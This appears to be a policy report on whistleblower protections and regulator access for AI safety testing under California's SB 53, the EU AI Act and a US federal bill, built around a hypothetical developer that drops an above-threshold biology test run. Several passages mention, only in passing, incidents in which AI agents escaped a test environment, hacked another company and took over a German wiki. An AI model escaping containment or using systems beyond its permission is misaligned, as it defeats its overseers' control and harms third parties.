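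The question about the number of incidents suggests that the Commission did not trust the existing reports to be complete. It had some reason for doubt, since outside researchers had found the wiki case and OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems. According to Bot Mutiny, the scientific panel had also warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported. A company that now gives the Commission an incomplete count risks a fine under Article 101, even if it had no duty to report each incident when it happened. The AI Office can thus obtain information about pre-release tests without first settling whether the Act covers them, although a company could refuse to answer by arguing that the question goes beyond Article 91.

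In an open letter, also summarised by Uuk, several civil-society groups ask EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They object that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and computing use.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not publicly found that either company broke the Act. If it fines one of them over the summer's incidents, the company can appeal to the EU's courts, which could decide how far the Act covers a model that escapes before its release.

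## Whistleblower protection for people who run or see the tests

When the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents they had had, the companies' own employees were best placed to check the answers. Employees are likewise best placed to check ordinary test results, because a transparency report or a Model Report can look complete without mentioning a run that the company threw away. Testers also know if the company gave them five days and called that adequate.

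An employee's tip can also show the AI Office or California's Attorney General where to look, and it could be as short as "ask for run seven."

Suppose the developer in the biology example ran its 200-question test nine times under its framework and published the average of six runs, 38%. One of the three missing runs scored 57%, above the 50% threshold, and there is no record of a technical fault. Three people find out:

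- an evaluator on the safety team, who read the logs;
- a freelancer whom the developer pays to grade the model's answers;
- an engineer outside the safety team, who manages the computing jobs and noticed nine jobs but only six results.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. In it, the California Legislature defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing certain information, or use a policy or contract to prevent the disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

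- a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger";
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting.

The employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to look into the problem. They can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, already took calls about possible violations of state and federal law. The list does not include journalists, outside auditors, the EU's AI Office, or Cal OES, even though companies send their incident reports to Cal OES.

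The ban on restrictive contracts responds to a complaint made in a June 2024 open letter, in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). According to the labour-law blog OnLabor, because SB 53 covers contracts as well as internal policies, a company can't get around it by asking employees to sign a sweeping non-disclosure agreement.

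Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing once a year. Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. Each month, they must update the person who made a disclosure on the investigation and what they have done in response. Every quarter, they must share the disclosures with their officers and directors, except any whom a disclosure accuses of wrongdoing.

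This channel has two weaknesses. If only four people had access to the logs of all nine runs, a manager may be able to work out who sent a report. Also, an employee needs just a good-faith belief to use the channel, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded suspicion could therefore file a report and have no protection under SB 53 if they were identified.

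An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that whistleblowing was more likely than not a contributing factor in the developer's action against them. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. For example, if it fired an evaluator for poor performance two weeks after the disclosure, a bad review from the previous year would help its case, but a first bad review written after the disclosure would not.

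A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. The employee only has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. However, SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million does not apply to retaliation, so enforcement depends largely on whether the employee is willing to sue.

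There seem to be no public figures on how many reports covered employees have made. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about these reports every year. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, but the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

### The dropped run under California law

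The evaluator is almost certainly a covered employee, because a test of hazardous biology helps assess a catastrophic risk. The disclosure would be hard to justify as a warning of danger, because a score of 57% on written questions is weak evidence that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The disclosure is much easier to justify as a report of a violation. Leaving out the 57% result probably makes the published claim misleading, which SB 53 forbids. The evaluator needs only reasonable cause to believe this, so the protection would still apply even if the company later gave a good reason for dropping the run.

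The engineer probably isn't a covered employee, because managing computing jobs is not obviously a responsibility for "assessing, managing, or addressing" risk. The engineer can instead rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, explains that this section covers employees in all industries. It protects them when they tell a government agency or someone with authority over them about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law.

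SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not covered employees. The engineer could therefore report the misleading claim to the Attorney General, a manager or Cal OES, but SB 53 does not entitle the engineer to use the anonymous internal channel. Another California law, SB 497, may help the engineer prove retaliation. Under that law, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), courts must presume that a punishment within 90 days of a protected disclosure is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

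The freelancer is in the weakest position because both laws protect employees. The developer could probably end the contract without breaking either law, unless a court decided that the freelancer was really an employee.

People who work for outside testing firms face a similar problem. Gitau and colleagues note that these workers are well placed to see whether a developer reported its results selectively or set up a test in a way that understated a model's abilities. The general law would probably stop a Californian testing firm from firing an employee for reporting this to the state, but it would not stop the developer from dropping the firm.

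The outcome changes if the developer broke no law. Suppose it cut the biology test from 20 days to five, had never promised a particular length in its framework, and published nothing misleading about the test. The engineer would have no violation to report. The evaluator would need reasonable cause to believe there was a danger of catastrophe, but rushing a test mostly means that nobody knows how dangerous the model is.

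### Did late amendments gut the protection?

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), published by the San Francisco Public Press, reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* objects instead that the law relies on an "ambiguously defined subset of employees" to report concrete catastrophic risks, because companies need not report the specifics of a risk until it has caused harm.

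Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the narrow definitions and the lack of compensatory or punitive damages. It predicts that the many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive.

American financial law shows how much a narrow definition can matter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud. According to Gitau and colleagues, two senators who wrote its whistleblower provision complained that narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries.

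The main defence of SB 53 is that it adds to the general whistleblower law and doesn't replace it. LawAI describes the new provisions as an extension of the existing framework. Covered employees can now report some dangers that are not illegal, and other employees keep the protections they had. The general law is easy to overlook. The expert group that advised Governor Newsom did not mention it in its draft report, as LawAI noted in its comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025).

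Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who advised signatories of the 2024 letter, told TIME it was crucial for whistleblower protection to cover more than reports of illegal activity. But he worried that employees would stay silent because they were unsure what the law protected, and he would have preferred a "good faith" standard.

The defenders are mostly right about the dropped run. Misleading the public about the test is a violation, so the engineer has real protection despite the narrow definition of a covered employee. Covered employees can report violations of SB 53 whatever the size of the risk. Sayidali and colleagues write that the law protects safety disclosures only if the risk reaches the catastrophic threshold, but that limit applies only to warnings about danger.

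The critics are right about dangers that break no law. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned the state in June 2026 that a model might escape from its test environment and hack another company. The hack that followed was serious but fell far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. To qualify for SB 53's protection, a covered employee would have had to reasonably foresee something much worse. An engineer outside the safety team would have had no protection unless the weak containment was illegal. The critics' word "illusion" also fairly describes the protection for freelancers.

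### Protection in the EU

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive (2019/1937) requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to breaches of the Act, and that protection began on 2 August 2026.

The Directive covers far more people than SB 53 does. Koivula and Koch's guide for potential whistleblowers lists employees, the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, job applicants, subcontractors, suppliers and former workers. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation. If an employer punishes a whistleblower, it has to show that the report was not the reason. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay.

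Under the Directive, whistleblowers can report to their company, to a public authority, or to both at once. Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The Directive protects people who go to the press only if an earlier report has not led to appropriate action in time, if there is imminent danger to the public, or if they have good reason to fear retaliation or collusion by the authorities. SB 53 has no equivalent protection for going to the press.

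If the evaluator, the engineer and the freelancer in the biology example all work for the developer's Paris office under French contracts, the Directive should protect all three, whether or not testing is part of their job. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the AI Act. They would have a good argument, since the Act requires the developer to document its evaluation results in detail. The argument is less certain if they know only that the developer broke the Code, because that is not automatically a breach of the Act.

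Under the Directive, they can disclose trade secrets only when doing so is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. Sending the AI Office the log of the missing run would therefore be easier to justify than sending the whole set of test questions.

Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Every member state has its own version of the law, and in 2024 the Commission found that several needed to improve theirs, including their protection against retaliation.

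The largest gap in protection is for people outside Europe, because the Directive protects someone only if EU law governs their working relationship. An evaluator at a San Francisco headquarters with a Californian contract could tell the AI Office about the dropped run, but the Directive would not protect them. California's laws might not help either. The AI Office is not on SB 53's list of recipients, and the state's general whistleblower law covers breaches of federal, state and local law, not of EU law. The evaluator would be safer reporting the misleading claim to California's Attorney General.

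#### The AI Office's reporting tool

On 24 November 2025, the Commission opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the Act to the AI Office, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that, without giving their names, people can report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

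The follow-up questions are especially useful for safety tests. If the engineer wrote that three runs were missing, the AI Office could ask for dates and job numbers, then formally request the logs for those runs from the developer.

According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and explains within 14 whether it can handle the case. It has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to give feedback on what it has done. Before August 2026, confidentiality was the main protection for people who used the tool, and it still is for the evaluator in San Francisco.

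The Commission does not seem to have published how many reports it has received. The AI Office may be unable to reveal much about individual cases, but a yearly total would help show whether employees know about the tool and trust it.

#### The Code's promise not to retaliate

Under Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues list seven example indicators of such a culture. One is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year. Another is that people actively use the internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports. The last is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has reasonable grounds to believe.

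This last example is broader than SB 53 in some respects. It applies to "any person" who learned the information through work for the company, which would include the freelancer and the evaluator in San Francisco. It also covers information about systemic risks even if nobody has broken the law, so someone could use it to report the five-day test.

But these are examples of indicators, not separate duties, and the list ends with "and/or", so a company could argue on other grounds that it has a healthy culture. The Code also does not give workers a right to sue. If a signatory fired the freelancer for contacting the AI Office, the Office could treat the firing as evidence that the company was not following the Code, but that would not restore the freelancer's contract.

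### Other states and the federal bill

Most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, but Sayidali and colleagues identify New York's as an exception. That exception would matter most for the five-day test, where an employee might believe that a model was dangerous but be unable to identify a violation. Employees in both New York and Illinois could more easily report the dropped run once those states' reporting rules take effect in January 2027, because misleading claims about it would then be illegal there too.

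From 2028, employees in Illinois could also report concerns to the auditor their company has to hire, but telling a private auditor may not carry the same protection as telling the state.

There is no federal whistleblower law for AI companies yet. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill was still in committee in June 2026, with no action since its introduction. Also in June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

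Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to their company, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and companies could not force them into private arbitration.

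The bill would still give weak protection to an evaluator who reported the dropped run. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, point out that it covers violations of federal but not state law. The misleading report violates SB 53, a state law, so the evaluator would have to find a federal violation or argue that the dropped run revealed a substantial and specific danger.

The evaluator might also have to show that the developer had failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. The bill does not define this phrase, and the developer could reply that it had reviewed the 57% run and judged it an outlier. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law has an "appropriately respond" requirement. They recommend deleting the phrase, adding violations of state AI laws, and extending protection to anyone who has access to a private model under a written agreement, which would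 cover the staff of outside testing firms.

The table shows who could safely report the dropped run to the authorities.

| Person | California | EU, if EU law governs the work | Federal bill, if passed as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator on the safety team | Yes, under SB 53 and the general law | Yes | Only if it shows a federal violation or a substantial danger |
| Engineer outside the safety team | Yes, under the general law | Yes | Same as the evaluator |
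| Freelancer paid by the developer | Probably not | Yes | Same as the evaluator |
| Employee of an outside testing firm | Probably, but only against the firm | Probably | Not against the developer |

### Why people may still stay silent

An employee may not know enough to recognise a problem. The engineer can see that three results are missing but not why, and the evaluator may not know what the report will contain until it is published. Large companies also divide work among teams, so different people may have dropped the run, written the report and approved the release. Each may have seen only part of what happened, and some may sincerely believe nothing was wrong.

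The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Karl Koch founded, runs a service called Third Opinion that insiders can use at this stage. It lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether it is normal to leave three of nine runs out of an average.

Money is another reason to stay silent. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He kept the equity because OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because the law protected him. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity, so roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year might be at stake in addition to salary. They say American courts have not settled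 whether "back pay" includes equity an employee has not yet fully earned, and they want the federal bill to cover such equity explicitly.

For employees on work visas, losing a job can also mean having to leave the country. A court might eventually order the company to rehire the employee, but by then the family may have moved. SB 53 does not mention visas, but the temporary court orders it allows could help if courts issue them quickly enough. Gitau and colleagues propose letting foreign workers who make a credible case of retaliation stay and work while their complaint is pending.

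Only a few companies build the most capable models, so even a well-paid citizen with good evidence who sues one of them and wins may find it hard to get a job at another. Retaliation is much harder to prove when a company refuses to hire someone than when it fires them.

Regulators therefore can't treat a lack of reports as evidence that companies ran their tests properly. If the California Attorney General's first published count, in 2027, is zero, it could mean that companies reported honestly, that employees did not know their rights, or that employees decided reporting was too risky.

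## Whether confidential access can replace public checking

A regulator's silence doesn't prove to the public that a developer tested honestly, just as a lack of whistleblower reports doesn't prove it to regulators. If the AI Office reads a Model Report and announces nothing, it may have found nothing wrong, missed a problem, or dealt with one privately. How far its confidential access can replace public checking depends on what it sees and how much it discloses.

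### Who would learn the eight facts

The developer in the biology example has published only "38%, below our threshold". The table shows what each group would learn about the test from the minimum the laws require, assuming the model is on the market.

| Fact | Public, EU Code | AI Office, EU Code | Public and state agencies, SB 53, New York and Illinois | Auditor, Illinois from 2028 | Evaluator who ran the test |
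|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and margin of error | High-level results at most | All relevant results | A summary of results | Yes, from the logs | Yes |
| Model version | No | Yes | No | Yes, from the logs | Yes |
| Elicitation | No | Yes | No | Yes, from the logs | Yes |
| Number of runs, including dropped ones | No | Only if it asks | No | Yes, if the records survive | Yes |
| Time allowed | No | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
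| Whether the threshold moved | Perhaps, from a summary of the framework | Yes, if the framework states it | Yes, if the framework states it | Yes, from dated drafts | Perhaps |
| Access of outside testers | No | Yes | The extent of their involvement | Probably | Perhaps |
| Sample transcripts | No | At least five per evaluation | No | Yes | Yes |

The three states share a column because their transparency reports have nearly the same contents and their agencies receive no fuller version. Illinois officials, however, will also get a redacted copy of each audit. The outside evaluators that the EU Code requires know about their own tests but not about runs that the developer dropped from its tests.

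For models on the market, the choice between confidential and public checking arises mostly in Europe, because Californian officials know no more about dropped runs than the public does. The EU's AI Office knows far more, but even it has to ask about them.

### What a company risks by misleading a regulator

The laws also differ greatly in the maximum fine for a dishonest report. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum is €600 million, or about 11 days of turnover. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 26 minutes of turnover, assuming a dollar equals a euro. California would have to prove around 600 violations to reach the EU figure. New York and Illinois, which allow $3 million for each repeat violation, would have to prove about 200.

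The chance of getting caught matters too. If a company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of paying the maximum fine, the expected cost would be €60 million in the EU and $100,000 in California. Even if it were certain to get caught, breaking the law would cost it little in California, apart from legal fees and bad publicity.

The €600 million is a maximum. *Article 101* of the AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Commission must first hear the company's side and take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has not yet fined any model provider, so nobody knows how close to the maximum its fines would be.

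### The case for confidentiality

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the Act as sending sensitive information in confidence to narrower audiences. This lets a regulator see information that no company would publish and that nobody should want published.

For formal evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show how the Commission used the model. In the biology example, experts could put the 200 questions to a version without safeguards, and the developer would not learn which prompts worked best. Giving the public the same access to a dangerous model would be reckless.

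Confidentiality also protects test questions and trade secrets, though, as with published reports, this hardly justifies hiding the number of runs.

Another argument for confidential access is that it encourages candour. A company might tell a regulator about a weakness in its monitoring but leave it out of a public report, where it would attract lawsuits and headlines. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute gives this argument some support, because OpenAI admitted in its system card that its internal monitoring had limits, and this strengthened the case against it. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative, which may also have encouraged companies to speak freely.

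However, confidentiality alone doesn't make companies candid. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents after the summer's hacks, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. The AI Office can now demand answers and seek a fine if those answers are misleading. These powers probably give companies a better reason to be candid than a promise of confidentiality does.

### The case against relying on it

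A regulator can use its access only if it has people to read what it receives. The AI Office has 38 staff working on AI safety and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. Cal OES has one AI specialist. The Commission can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but in judging their independence it must consider any contracts they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but many of the best testers earn their living from these companies, so a strict reading of the rule would leave few candidates.

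The regulator also depends on the developer for most of its evidence. The developer decides which results are "relevant", describes how it ran the tests and picks the sample transcripts.

Political pressure is harder for outsiders to notice. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that officials at a federal AI safety centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. This does not show that anyone has changed a test result, but if someone did, the public could hardly find out when the results and the reasoning are both secret.

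Companies can also press for weaker checks before a law passes. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature removed an audit requirement from its bill after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Journalists could compare drafts of the bill because it was public, but they might have no documents to compare if similar pressure led a regulator to drop a confidential inquiry.

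Finally, nobody outside the regulator can repeat its work. If an AI Office employee misreads a log, no outside researcher will see the log and point out the mistake. This is a serious loss, because outsiders noticed some of the most important problems of 2026. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and outside researchers found the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. An October 2026 review by METR found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, which is evidence that outside access can uncover problems.

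### How much can the public infer from silence?

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose 20% of developers' reports hide a bad result, as in the biology example, where the developer left out the 57%. The regulator reads every report and never accuses an honest developer. If it detects and publicly acts on a share *d* of the dishonest reports, the chance that a report hides something when the regulator has said nothing is:

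0.2(1 − *d*) / (0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8)

If 200 of 1,000 reports hide a bad result and the regulator publicly acts on 10% of those, it exposes 20 and leaves 980 reports, 180 of them dishonest. A reader who sees no announcement about a report should therefore lower the estimated chance that it is dishonest only from 20% to about 18%. If the regulator instead acts on 72%, it exposes 144. Of the remaining 856 reports, 56 are dishonest, so the estimate falls to about 6.5%.

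The share *d* is the chance that the regulator detects a hidden result multiplied by the chance that it speaks publicly once it has.

| Chance of detecting a hidden result | Chance of speaking publicly about it | Share exposed (*d*) | Public's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 18.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 2.4% |

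The regulator in the second row is excellent at finding hidden results but rarely talks about them. When it finds nothing in a report, it can be fairly confident in that report, because developers have hidden results in only 2.4% of such cases. The public knows only that the regulator has said nothing, and developers have hidden results in 18.5% of those cases, slightly more than with the much less capable regulator in the first row. Confidential access informs the public only if regulators can detect problems and will speak about them.

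A regulator that keeps its findings confidential can still protect people. If it privately made the biology developer add safeguards, the model would be safer even if the public never heard about the 57%. The prospect of an inspection may also deter some companies from hiding results, which would lower the 20%. Nobody knows the true figure, or the value of *d* for any of these regulators.

The calculation also depends on the regulator having had time to act. By early December 2026, the Commission had been able to enforce the rules for only four months, so people can infer little about any company's tests from the absence of a public finding. They can infer even less in California, where the Attorney General's office will neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

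### What the AI Office may say

The law limits what the AI Office can disclose. The Commission and everyone else who applies the AI Act must protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*. An exception applies when EU law permits disclosure of a trade secret, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

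The article also lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers, and requires them to delete it as soon as they no longer need it. A developer could argue that the AI Office doesn't strictly need the logs of three crashed runs. The AI Office could reasonably reply that it can't tell whether the runs crashed without seeing the logs.

But the AI Office can still issue warnings under Article 78, whose fourth paragraph preserves the authorities' rights and obligations on "the dissemination of warnings". The Office could say that a developer left out a result above its own threshold without revealing any code, prompt or test question. The developer might claim that the score itself is confidential business information, but that argument would be weak if the company had just published a different score from the same test.

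A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that the article favours companies because regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", while a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality. However, the enacted text applies "strictly necessary" to what authorities request, not to what they disclose. The worry about obstruction is reasonable, and the Commission partly addressed it in the implementing regulation of July 2026.

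That regulation covers information the Commission obtains for formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document and to supply a redacted version. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a real business secret if there is an "overriding interest".

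If the company disputes a disclosure, the process takes at least two weeks. The Commission must tell the company what it plans to disclose and allow a week for objections. If the company objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing anything. That is a long delay for a warning about a model people are already using, though a modest one for a report on last year's tests. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the European Commission's regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises SB 53 for having no emergency mechanism.

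Some of the AI Office's silence therefore appears to be a choice. When it sent its first requests in August, Henna Virkkunen would not tell Euractiv which companies had received them. A recipient's name does not seem to be a trade secret, and it is not obvious how naming a company that already has the request would harm an investigation, though the Commission might point out that Article 78 also protects the effectiveness of investigations.

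### What happened with antidepressants

Drug regulation is a good test of whether a regulator's access keeps the public well informed. Before a drug company runs a trial intended to support an application in the United States, it must register the trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and state exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the results with the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis. No AI regulator routinely has access this strong.

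*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compares the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with any journal articles published on each trial.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgment | Not published |
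|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive, including only 37 of those 48 (77%).

The drugs also looked more effective than they were. The effect size, a standardised measure of how much better patients did on the drug than on a placebo, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The published effect was therefore 32% too large overall, and 11% to 69% too large for individual drugs.

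The 11 negative or questionable trials published as positive are the closest parallel to the biology example. In each, the result the company had chosen in advance as the main one was not statistically significant, and the article highlighted a different, positive result. Nine of the articles left out the original main result. Turner and colleagues could not determine how much of the overall bias came from companies not submitting articles and how much from journals rejecting them.

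The FDA knew about all of these trials when it made its decisions, which protected the approval process from selective reporting but did not correct what doctors read. Outside researchers corrected that some 20 years after the oldest drug in the study was approved in 1987, and they could do so only because they could get the files. Colleagues had obtained the reviews of eight older drugs through the Freedom of Information Act, and the FDA had put the reviews of four newer ones on its website. By contrast, nobody can use California's public records law to obtain the summaries that Cal OES receives.

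The files a regulator releases may be incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, another analysis of FDA files, reports that the agency's disclosure left out the average improvement in nine well-run trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit. The researchers found the figures for four of them on a drug company's website.

The antidepressant figures can't be used to estimate how many AI reports hide bad results, because the circumstances differ. The FDA decides whether a drug may be sold, while the AI Office does not approve models before release. AI developers also publish their own test reports instead of submitting them to journals, and in California a misleading report is illegal. But the figures do show that a capable regulator can hold the full record for many years while the public record remains badly misleading.

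### The American federal arrangement

The US government also has confidential access to new models, under a voluntary framework for testing them before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. In the EU, the evidence is secret too, but the rules are public.

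The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and went to court. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

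- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cited as the record of its legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

The government said that disclosing some of this could cause "grave damage to national security". It also claimed exemptions for confidential commercial information and internal legal advice. The list of trusted partners may well deserve protection, since it comes from companies' customer lists, but the case for withholding every line of the framework seems weaker. The EU has published its Code of Practice and its rules on evaluations, and this does not appear to have helped anyone build a weapon. A court could still order the government to release some of the records.

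Because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know which companies take part, which models it covers or what the government looks for. They can't guess at *d*, so they have no basis for inferring from a model's release that it passed a good test. Participation is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a question can presumably withdraw.

The federal government can also subpoena records that a company would never volunteer. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. But the agency polices unfair or deceptive business practices, so it would be more interested in whether the biology developer misled its customers than in whether the developer gave the model enough attempts.

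### Courses between secrecy and publication

A regulator can keep the evidence confidential and publish its conclusions. For the biology test, the AI Office could write: "We compared the logs with the report. The developer left out three of nine runs, including one that scored above the threshold." The public would learn the most important fact without seeing any hazardous detail.

Regulators would help even more by publishing a finding for every report they review, including those in which they find no problems. Readers could then tell a report that passed review from one that nobody had reviewed. In the illustration above, a published all-clear from the regulator with a 90% detection rate would lower the public's estimate from 20% to 2.4%, the same as the regulator's own. However, an all-clear based on a weak review could falsely reassure readers. A regulator could measure its detection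 rate by planting known problems in some old reports and giving them to its staff to review, and then publish the result.

The AI Office could start doing this without a new law, because Article 78 protects secrets but doesn't cover conclusions. Cal OES would find it much harder, because it can't check the summaries it receives and can say little about them.

#### Test plans lodged before testing

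The FDA can spot a missing trial or a changed outcome because it receives the plan first. An AI developer could likewise file its test plan with a regulator before testing starts. The biology plan might specify 200 questions, a search tool, ten attempts per question, nine runs and a threshold of 50%. The regulator could then see that a report based on six runs didn't match the plan.

The developer could keep the plan private at first and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the plan's text and changes if anyone alters that text. When the developer later released the plan, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the developer had not rewritten it after seeing the results.

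Some evidence suggests that advance registration helps. In a follow-up to the 2008 article, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By then, journals and American law required companies to register many trials publicly. Companies reported 47% of the negative trials honestly, up from 11% for the older drugs (the 2008 article counted 3 of 36, or 8%). The exaggeration of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Lawsuits and changing attitudes may also have contributed to these improvements.

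The follow-up also shows how a company can get around a registered plan. Two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine had each failed on the main outcome. The published article combined them and used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, which produced a significant result. Under the original method, the combined result was not significant (*p* = 0.27). Readers of the article's summary would not have known this, but the FDA had the original plan.

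Enforcement also matters. According to the follow-up, companies and other sponsors had run up more than $5 billion in potential fines under the American reporting law, and the government had not collected them.

AI tests are easier to hide than drug trials, which would make them harder to police. A drug trial takes months and involves hundreds of patients and doctors, whereas a developer can run 200 questions in an afternoon, see the score, and then file a plan for a test it knows the model will pass. The regulator would need records of computing jobs to rule this out. Plans would also have to allow for dated changes, because testers often discover better ways to elicit a model's abilities as they work.

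#### Statements by auditors

An outside auditor can see the logs and publish an opinion without releasing them. Illinois will require a published summary of each audit, but readers may learn only that a company "substantially complied". The summaries would be more useful if auditors answered the same few questions about every developer, such as whether the report included every run and whether the threshold was fixed before testing began. Readers could then compare companies and see which questions an auditor had not answered.

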